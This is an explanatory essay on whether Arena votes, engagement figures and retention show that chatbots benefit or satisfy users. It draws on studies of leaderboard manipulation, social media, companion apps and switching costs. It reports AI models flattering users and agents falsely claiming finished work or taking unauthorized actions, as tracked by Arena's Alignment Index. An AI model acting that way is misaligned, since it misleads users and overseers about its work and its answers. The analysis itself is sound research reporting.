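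The researchers used stored data instead of attacking the live site, so they did not have to get past any checks Arena runs. Faking the same percentage of votes would also take more effort if there were more votes in total. But they found that people can often work out which model wrote an answer, so hiding the names gives less protection than it seems to. Honest voters who recognize a favorite model's style aren't voting blind either.

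A few votes can decide first place even if nobody cheats. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) examined 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and found that reversing three votes or deleting five could change the top model.

The researchers had searched for the most influential votes. When they instead altered 30 votes at random, the overall order barely changed. They also tried a stricter test, which counted a change only if the new leader was ahead by more than the margins of error. This took about 13 times as many alterations on average across their datasets. In the same analysis of almost 110,000 basketball results, reversing 15 was enough to change the top team. The most likely explanation is that the leading competitors are often nearly tied. Being first rather than second may therefore mean very little,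 but a few votes are unlikely to account for a lead of 100 points.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. If a developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. In 2025, Arena promised this mark only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and said it would last for 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

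Arena made other changes in response to the Maverick episode. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its wider release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt when Arena tested a public model, which could have let them adjust the model's manner for voters. That option no longer appears in the current rules.

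Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It has not adopted their first recommendation, to publish the score of every private variant permanently. Publishing these scores would be more informative than a preliminary label, because readers could see how many attempts a developer had needed.

Arena has also become a large business. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use them to improve their models, including for "user preferences". Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

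There is no evidence here that paying customers get better ranks, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. The more serious worry is that Arena sells labs the means to appeal to the same kind of people who then judge their models. Labs can then aim for votes, which makes a rise in the rankings weaker evidence that their models have improved in other ways.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using preference models trained on millions of its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This is faster than waiting for people to vote, but the scores will inherit the voters' biases.

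Some of Arena's other new measures depend less on taste. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The index tracks whether agents take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work that they haven't. Visitors comparing two polished answers could easily miss all of these problems, since a false report of success can read just like a true one.

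Arena also doesn't use pairwise votes for its separate leaderboard for agents, whose method it updated in November 2026. It randomly varies the parts of an agent, including the model that directs it, and looks at signals such as whether the task succeeded, what users said about it and how well the agent recovered from errors. Users' opinions still count, but Arena can compare them with what the agent did.

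### What blind votes add to usage figures

Despite these problems, Arena's votes measure people's preference for the answers themselves better than usage figures do. Return visits to ChatGPT partly reflect habit, advertising, an employer's contract or years of saved conversations. A voter on Arena sees two answers side by side, without brand names, and loses nothing by choosing the one from an unfamiliar model. A new company's model can therefore be compared on nearly equal terms with one that a billion people already use.

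Suppose a company has 60% of the market but loses 60% of blind votes to a small rival, on prompts typical of its own users. The votes would suggest that many of its users stay for some reason other than its answers, though its market share alone would suggest that they like its answers best. The reason could be a bad one, such as the trouble of moving their records, but it could also be a lower price, better privacy or an assistant that remembers a user's allergies, all of which a blind comparison leaves out.

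Voters who can't see a model's name can still be swayed by its flattery. OpenAI's HH model did well when users compared its answers with those of other versions, and it might have done well on Arena too, but outsiders could then have studied some of the votes. Fleisig, Oyarhoseini and their colleagues found weaknesses in Arena's rankings by analyzing data that Arena had released. Outsiders could not do the same for the trial of HH.

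## Does more use mean more benefit?

Unlike a vote on Arena, which records a judgment about an answer, engagement and retention figures record only what people do. Anyone who cites them as evidence of benefit must assume that people spend longer with a product because it is good for them. Economists and computer scientists who study social media have worked out when that assumption should hold, and several experiments have tested it.

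### A model of unwanted use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may wish the host had put them somewhere else. A host who sees only the empty bowl can't tell which, and refilling it could make things worse.

Their model describes someone going through a feed of posts or videos one item at a time. Two parts of the user share control. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. System 1 is impulsive and reacts faster. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to continue.

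Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v*, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time it takes to view one item;
- *q*, the **span** of the content, which is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more;
- *p*, the **moreishness** of the content, which is the chance that an item hooks system 1.

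A session has two parts. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item. After that the user gets nothing from the content and loses *W* on each further item, but system 1 keeps the session going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the two parts together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

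expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The user also relies on System 2 to decide whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open it, and both figures are zero.

Suppose two products both offer items worth 3 to a user whose time is worth 1 per item. One keeps providing that value over many items and is easy to stop using, while the other provides it for only a few items and is hard to stop using.

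| | Span (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Hard-to-stop product | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The server logs show five items per session for both products, but users of the hard-to-stop one gain only a tenth as much.

Now suppose its developer raises moreishness from 0.75 to 0.79. Sessions get about 15% longer, which would look like a success in an A/B test, but the user's gain falls from 1 to about 0.24. If moreishness goes above 0.8, a visit leaves the user worse off, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. This could explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest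 users.

The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, and it harms them only because it treats time spent as a sign of happiness. So a company can't answer the objection just by pointing to its good intentions.

### When is engagement a fair guide?

If system 1 plays no part and every item is equally valuable, longer sessions mean that users are better off. But removing impulse isn't enough, because a product can also hold people longer by giving them less at a time. Suppose the good product's span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the value of each item falls from 3 to 1.5. Sessions double to ten items, and utility falls from 10 to 5, even though nobody stays longer than they want to.

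Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over ten messages would also increase use without adding benefit, and its users might never feel hooked.

In the model, the most engaging content can fail to be the best for users only if it is more moreish than the best content, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. When neither moreishness nor value varies much, maximizing engagement does little damage. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 5%, the value of an item stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best content would produce five-item sessions, then users lose at most about 1.2 out of a possible 10 or so.

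It is unclear how well chatbots meet these conditions. A video feed can start the next item automatically, but a chatbot user usually has to type something, which gives system 2 a chance to intervene. That should make chatbots less moreish than feeds. But when a reply ends with an offer to do more, the user only has to type "yes". Messages also vary enormously in value, from a repaired spreadsheet to idle chat, so the total number of messages is a poor measure of total benefit even if nobody overuses the product.

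Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could learn more by asking people how long they had meant to stay. Users of the hard-to-stop product would say they had meant to view two items, but the logs would record five. Ratings collected after each session could also help. If moreishness exceeds span, the benefit of a session must eventually fall as sessions get longer, so falling satisfaction among people with very long sessions would be a warning.

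The model has limits that matter for chatbots. It assumes that items are unrelated to one another and that seeing them doesn't change users or the rest of their lives. The researchers note that it therefore leaves out an important feature of addiction, that past use changes how much someone enjoys later use or suffers without it.

### Evidence from social media

Researchers can learn what a product does for people by taking it away. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Their subjective well-being improved. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone. Their political views became less polarized, but they knew less about the news, so Facebook had also been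 benefiting them.

After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it less and put a lower price on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. The $172 billion estimate of what AI tools are worth to Americans each year could be too high for the same reason. A month without chatbots might lower the value people put on them, although it could also remind people how useful they are.

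A product can be worth having even if engagement is a bad guide to what it should show people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied how good a guide engagement is on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted reactions such as retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

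Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets also expressed much more anger and left readers angrier.

So an algorithm can measurably increase the time people spend while hardly changing how satisfied they say they are, and the average can hide a subject on which the two move in opposite directions. This doesn't show that engagement usually selects things people dislike, because across all tweets the algorithm gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted. People may also understate their liking for gossip and arguments when a researcher asks.

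Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, so asking people what they want to see mostly protects the person who answers. A real feed might do better, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

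### Do the heaviest chatbot users fare worst?

In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large studies of what heavy ChatGPT use is associated with. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

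People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month and saw less of other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

For its half of the project, OpenAI used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers also analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of heavy voice users accounted for much of the intense emotional use. These users were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. According to the summary, platform-wide averages may not reveal what happens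 to such a small group.

None of this shows that heavy use made people lonely, because the researchers randomized the type of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. People who are already lonely may talk to ChatGPT for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces that problem, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier by the fourth week. OpenAI calls the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes a correlation.

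The trial's heavy users also spent fairly little time with the chatbot. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. It had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

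The randomized parts of the trial are more reassuring. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for people using text. Yet OpenAI reports that the expressive voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice, so it increased use without detectable harm on average. The difference in use was less than two minutes a day, though, and voice seemed less beneficial among people who used it longest.

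### Two weeks without AI

A later trial gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

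The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. If the two groups started out equally lonely and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who abstained would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. Those who abstained also saw more people face to face and felt better supported. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

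The researchers found no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being. Time spent working didn't change significantly either, although the trial didn't measure how much work people got done.

Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had abstained for longer were still less lonely, and they reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

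These results need some caution because participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this. The study also included only people who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would have demanded much more were excluded, and they may be the ones who benefit most from AI.

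The trial provides little evidence that harm grows steadily with use. People who spent more time with AI each day before the trial did not benefit more from giving it up, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates may have hidden a real difference. But if the pattern is real, minutes per day matter less than how far AI has become part of someone's routine. Capping daily use might then do little to reduce loneliness, and a developer couldn't rule the problem out by pointing to short daily sessions.

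Chatbots could also make usage figures look better for a bad reason if they displace other people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, *W*, the value of the user's other options, is fixed. Suppose an evening has room for ten items, and someone spends half of it on the hard-to-stop product. She gets two items worth 3 each from that half and spends the other half with friends, which is worth 1 per item. Her total is 11, compared with 10 without the product.

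After a year she has drifted away from her friends, and time away from the product is worth only 0.5 per item. Her evening is now worth 8.5 with the product and 5 without it, so the product appears to add 3.5 instead of 1. She has more reason to come back, but her evenings are worse than before she started using it. The effects in Zhao and colleagues' trial are much too small to show that this happens to the typical user. The example only shows how use could grow while someone's life gets worse.

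### Companion apps

Displacement is a bigger worry for apps that sell companionship, though there is good evidence that they help in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, partly because people felt heard. This helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not.

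In another study in the review, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot. Participants paired with a peer had met them briefly beforehand, which may have given the peer an advantage. Whether an app helps therefore depends on what it replaces. It may be good for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone and bad for someone who would otherwise call a friend, and usage logs would look the same for both.

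The evidence over longer periods is less encouraging but also weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play roles such as fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. In the second survey, people who were more deeply engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

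This link was small. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Multiplying that by the link between time with others and well-being gives a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so it is unclear which changed first. For example, people may turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up survey, and they may have fared differently.

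By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had quit Character.AI. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were the least likely to quit, while using them mainly for companionship made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore found the lowest well-being, by a small margin, among the kind of users an engagement metric would count as the product's greatest successes.

### What developers aim for

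Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that the decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and OpenAI used it to help decide which version of GPT-4o to release.

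OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In August 2025 it wrote that it wanted ChatGPT to help people solve a problem "and then get back to your life". It argued that its interests match those of its users, since people ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe.

One can reasonably defend return visits as a metric. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle and closes the app once she has the answer has a short session because the answer was good. If she returns the next week with a question about her boiler, that is some evidence that the first visit helped. Suppose an assistant takes three messages to settle a question, and its average user asks ten questions a month. A new version settles each question in one message, and the average user starts asking 15. Monthly messages per user fall from 30 to 15, although the assistant now settles 50% more questions.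 A company that counted messages would reject the better version, but it would probably keep it if it counted return visits instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this defense. System 1 can prolong a session, but system 2 decides whether to start one, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long stay. However, a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The good product and the hard-to-stop one both keep their users, even though one is worth ten times as much.

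The model also assumes that people foresee how a visit will go. A notification or a habit may get them to open the app without thinking. Others come back because the first answer didn't work, or because a chatbot soothes the same worry every evening without resolving it.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The goal is consistent with the August statement, which rejected time spent but not return visits. The company could reach it without attracting new users. If people used ChatGPT four days a week on average, an increase to 4.2 days, or one more day every five weeks, would be enough. Either better answers or a more flattering tone could produce that increase.

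OpenAI has also done things that could reduce use, such as having ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such reminders hardly affect people who stay because they want to, but they can shorten sessions and leave users better off when the content is very moreish. So if the reminders cut long sessions sharply, many people had probably been staying longer than they meant to.

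Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company's models should behave and says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because the relationship is good for us, not because we feel compelled to. This is a better standard than the number of visits, but we can't tell from usage logs whether Claude meets it.

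The way companies train and sell their models can also undermine good intentions. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, argues that commercial rewards for immediate engagement add to the problems of training on users' immediate preferences, especially in emotional support and life advice.

Advertising could strengthen those incentives. A company pays for the computing power each message uses, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether a question takes one message or ten. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has some reason to prefer short conversations, as long as people keep paying. With advertising, a longer conversation gives the company more chances to show an ad.

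In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and said it would not optimize for time spent. The following month, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of ads, partly because ads would give it a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscriptions, so forgoing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

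OpenAI's promise about time spent would be hard for outsiders to check. A company that aims for more daily visits will often also increase total time spent, even if no one there sets a target for time.

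## Does staying with a system show that people accept it?

Retention figures can also support the claim that people accept how a chatbot behaves, but how strongly they support it depends on how hard it is to leave. The argument is that people who dislike the chatbot's behavior can leave, so those who stay must find it acceptable.

Suppose a user compares her assistant with the best alternative she knows of. Let *V* be what each is worth to her per month, and let *S* be her switching cost, with any one-off trouble spread over the months she expects to use the new system. She stays as long as

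V(present) ≥ V(alternative) − S,

which is the same as

V(alternative) − V(present) ≤ S.

Staying therefore shows only that her assistant falls short of the alternative by no more than the switching cost.

Suppose a user's assistant is worth $20 a month to her, a rival would be worth $26, and the trouble of switching is equivalent to $8 a month over a year, or about $96 in total. After the switching cost, the rival is worth only $18 a month, so she stays with the assistant she likes less. The developer could make her assistant $2 a month worse without losing her. If the switching cost falls to $3 a month, the rival is worth $23 and she leaves, although neither assistant has changed. If another user stays when the cost is $3, we learn that his assistant is at most $3 a month worse for him than the alternative.

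The values in the formula are the user's own estimates, so people also stay because they don't know about the alternatives. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, by Zou (2026) of the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Almost all had heard of ChatGPT, but only 79% had heard of Claude and 47% of Perplexity.

### What keeps people where they are

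An assistant that has learned someone's job, allergies and writing style has an advantage over one that starts from nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who switch assistants lose this memory and must teach the new one their preferences again. It adds that the loss is psychological as well as practical when the history includes intimate disclosures. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares switching to "a cognitive amputation".

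These arguments are theoretical, and users don't seem to feel trapped by what their assistants remember. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor asked people what they most wished their assistant had, and long-term memory was the second most common request, after image and video generation.

Memory also makes the assistant better, so it isn't obvious whether to count it as a benefit or as a barrier to switching. One way to separate the two is to ask which assistant the user would choose if both had the same memories of her. If she would choose the rival, she is staying because her current assistant has her history.

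People who build their work around one provider face a similar problem, because their prompts, templates and code may not work as well with another model. Some of the users who protested the removal of GPT-4o were in this position. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would downgrade, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The 30 may value ChatGPT at far more than they pay for it or dread the work of switching, and their answers don't show which.

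Many people never chose their assistant. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for the research organization Epoch AI and asked those who had used certain assistants in the past week how they had reached them, allowing more than one answer.

| | Went to its own site or app | Used it inside another product | Saw an AI answer while searching or browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 39% | 32% | 47% |
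| Microsoft Copilot | 42% | 61% | 23% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 55% | 40% |

Someone who reads the summary above her Google results counts as a Gemini user, but she may only have wanted to search the web. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of Android users in its data used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone and iPad users, and attributes the gap mainly to default placement. That explanation is plausible because Google makes Android, but Android buyers may also like Google's products more.

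Some people use an AI system because their employer or school chose it. Among people who had used AI for work in the past week, 44% had used a service that their employer paid for or provided, according to Ipsos. Zou found that 79% of ChatGPT's paying users paid for it themselves, compared with 28% of Copilot's. An employee whose firm allows only Copilot may have to change jobs to switch assistants, so her daily use is very weak evidence that she accepts how it behaves.

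Emotional attachment probably affects fewer people but may make it harder for them to leave. In the year-long study of Character.AI, the most intensive users were the least likely to quit. Someone attached to a particular chatbot may not feel the same about a rival, even one with the same memories. Only 10% of the AI users in the Ipsos survey had ever used it for friendship or companionship, but in most of Zou's age groups about a third used it for companionship. Zou recruited from an online panel, whose members may be keener users.

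### What makes it easier to leave

ChatGPT and several other assistants let users download their past conversations. Anthropic also lets people import what their old assistant remembers about them, by asking it to write this out and pasting the result into Claude. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will handle the whole move, including converting the data and testing that everything works. The work of switching would then no longer lock users in, but context that a company doesn't let them export and other people's refusal to move still would.

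The law helps users transfer some of that context. Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a machine-readable format and to pass it on to another company. European regulators interpret this to include data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers. The right may therefore cover a user's messages but not an assistant's conclusions about her personality, which could be the hardest to rebuild. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that portability is increasingly important in the data economy, and notes that most academic research has dealt with Article 20 and later EU rules.

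Portability can also create a new dependence. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that people could collect their data from many platforms and have a language model personalize services for them. But it acknowledges that they would currently have to send all that data to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would see their whole digital life instead of a fragment of it. In the long term, it proposes running the model on the user's own device.

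That requires an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it. No company can withdraw or alter a copy that someone already has, so a person who relied on such a model at work or in the evenings could keep it. But running one takes suitable hardware and some skill. Users of Meta's open-weight Llama models were the least satisfied in the survey by Awan and colleagues, who suspect this was because the models were hard to set up rather than because of their quality. The survey included only 21 Llama users, and most had reached Llama through other companies' interfaces.

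Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 into how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened one in December 2025 into WhatsApp terms that restricted rival AI providers. Both cases concern which assistants people come across, so even if the regulators succeed, they won't make it easier for users to move years of conversations to another assistant.

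### How many people use several assistants?

The best evidence against strong lock-in is that many people already use more than one assistant. Someone with accounts at two companies can move her next question with almost no effort. Awan and colleagues even call switching costs "negligible", because a user only has to open another browser tab. But estimates of how many people use more than one assistant range from one in seven to four in five. The lowest comes from Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which uses data on mobile apps.

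| Source | People studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | 170 mostly tech-minded users, late 2025 | Used two or more in six months | 82% |
| Zou | US assistant users, June 2026 | Had tried a second assistant | About 80% |
| Zou | The same users | Relied on different assistants for different tasks | About 43% |
| Apptopia | US app users, spring 2026 | Opened two or more apps at least five times in a month | 14% |

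The estimates probably differ mostly because they define use differently. Many people try a second assistant, but far fewer rely on one. The 14% figure is probably too low because it leaves out websites and assistants built into other products. The 82% figure is probably too high for the general public because the researchers recruited mainly from online technology forums. The Ipsos survey used a random sample of the population. Respondents who had used any AI service in the past week had used about 1.7 on average, though some had only seen an AI summary in their search results.

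People who use several assistants aren't always content with their options. Among the 45 Claude users surveyed by Awan and colleagues, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude. They may have been looking for something better. The researchers found no such clear pattern for ChatGPT or Gemini.

Market shares have also moved quickly. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, as Nolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. In March 2026 its share of unique users across apps and the web fell below half for the first time, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Strong lock-in would have made these falls less likely. But the market was growing, so a company could lose share without losing users if most newcomers went elsewhere.

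Apptopia looked at people who had one chatbot app and downloaded another, comparing their use in the 30 days before and after the download. In three of the four pairs of apps, they kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. A company that looked only at retention would have missed that drop, because someone who moves her most important work to a rival but still asks ChatGPT for recipes counts as a retained user.

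Most people probably have little to lose by leaving an AI system, because few have used one enough to build up a history that would be painful to abandon. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on only one day, and 62% had given it only one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most. The 6% who relied on it heavily throughout that day may have much more to lose. The users who look most loyal in the logs are therefore likely to be the ones who would find it hardest to leave.

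### When leaving costs nothing

Even without switching costs, a user can only choose among the systems that exist. Suppose two assistants would be worth $20 and $18 a month to her if they were candid, but both flatter her, which makes each worth $6 less. She chooses the first, now worth $14, over the second, worth $12. She would make the same choice if flattery lowered their values by $10 or not at all, because a fault that lowers both equally doesn't change which is worth more. If she keeps using the first assistant rather than giving up AI altogether, that shows only that flattery lowers its value to her by less than $20.

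The example is realistic because all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested tended to take the user's side. Competition could solve the problem if one developer offered a candid assistant, but only if users recognized flattery as a fault.

People also can't accept or reject a practice they don't know about. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trains on those conversations. Their choices between hypothetical subscription plans implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. These are stated preferences, which may overstate what people would actually pay. But if a user would pay to avoid human review and doesn't know that it happens, her staying doesn't show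 whether she accepts it.

Other people's choices can trap users too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students what it would take for them to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users surveyed in summer 2023.

The students first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would generate an offer and that a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was at least as high as the amount she had named. A student who asked for more than she needed could therefore miss out on an offer she wanted.

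Next, the students imagined that the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to deactivate for money, and named a price again. Finally, they chose between changing nothing and having the accounts of all participating students deactivated, including their own. This time they could either demand money or offer to pay. The researchers said they would carry out one of these two large-scale versions if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at the university.

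| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if others were also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user thus needed $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by separating two comparisons. Let *u*(1) be the value of using the product when others use it and *u*(0) the value of not using it when others do, and count a world without the product as zero. A user is in a trap if

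u(0) < u(1) < 0.

TikTok users would, on average, rather use it than be left out, but they would prefer that it didn't exist. Taken at face value, the averages mean that using TikTok leaves them $24 worse off than if it didn't exist, while quitting alone leaves them $79 worse off. The $55 difference is what users wanted in return for quitting alone. The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out. People who don't use TikTok were even keener to see it go, and including them raises the average amount people would pay for everyone to quit together to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

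The averages may not hold for students in general, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the apps more, but 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. When the researchers ran the experiment with navigation apps, users on average wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing access, so the results for TikTok and Instagram don't just reflect a general dislike of phones.

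For most purposes chatbots are probably more like maps than like TikTok, since people don't feel left out when a neighbor gets help with a recipe. Competitive uses are different. If a university grades on a curve and most students polish their essays with a chatbot, a student who would rather write her own may use one to avoid falling behind, and she may wish that nobody had it. Usage logs would record her only as a regular user. The estimate that AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to Americans would also miss her preference, because it is based on how much money people would need to give up AI while everyone else keeps it.

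### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organization lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

A company loses money when users leave, so managers pay attention, but users rarely explain why they canceled. Sometimes the timing suggests a reason. The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. These users were apparently objecting to the contract rather than to ChatGPT's answers, but without news of the contract, OpenAI might have blamed a bad update.

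Voicing a complaint takes more effort than uninstalling a chatbot, but it lets users explain what is wrong. When Awan and colleagues asked active chatbot users about their frustrations, 38 of the 170 answers mentioned invented facts and sources, and 26 mentioned refusals or censorship. These users had stayed without accepting everything about the chatbots. Only five complained of sycophancy, which suggests that complaints, like ratings, mostly reveal the faults that people notice.

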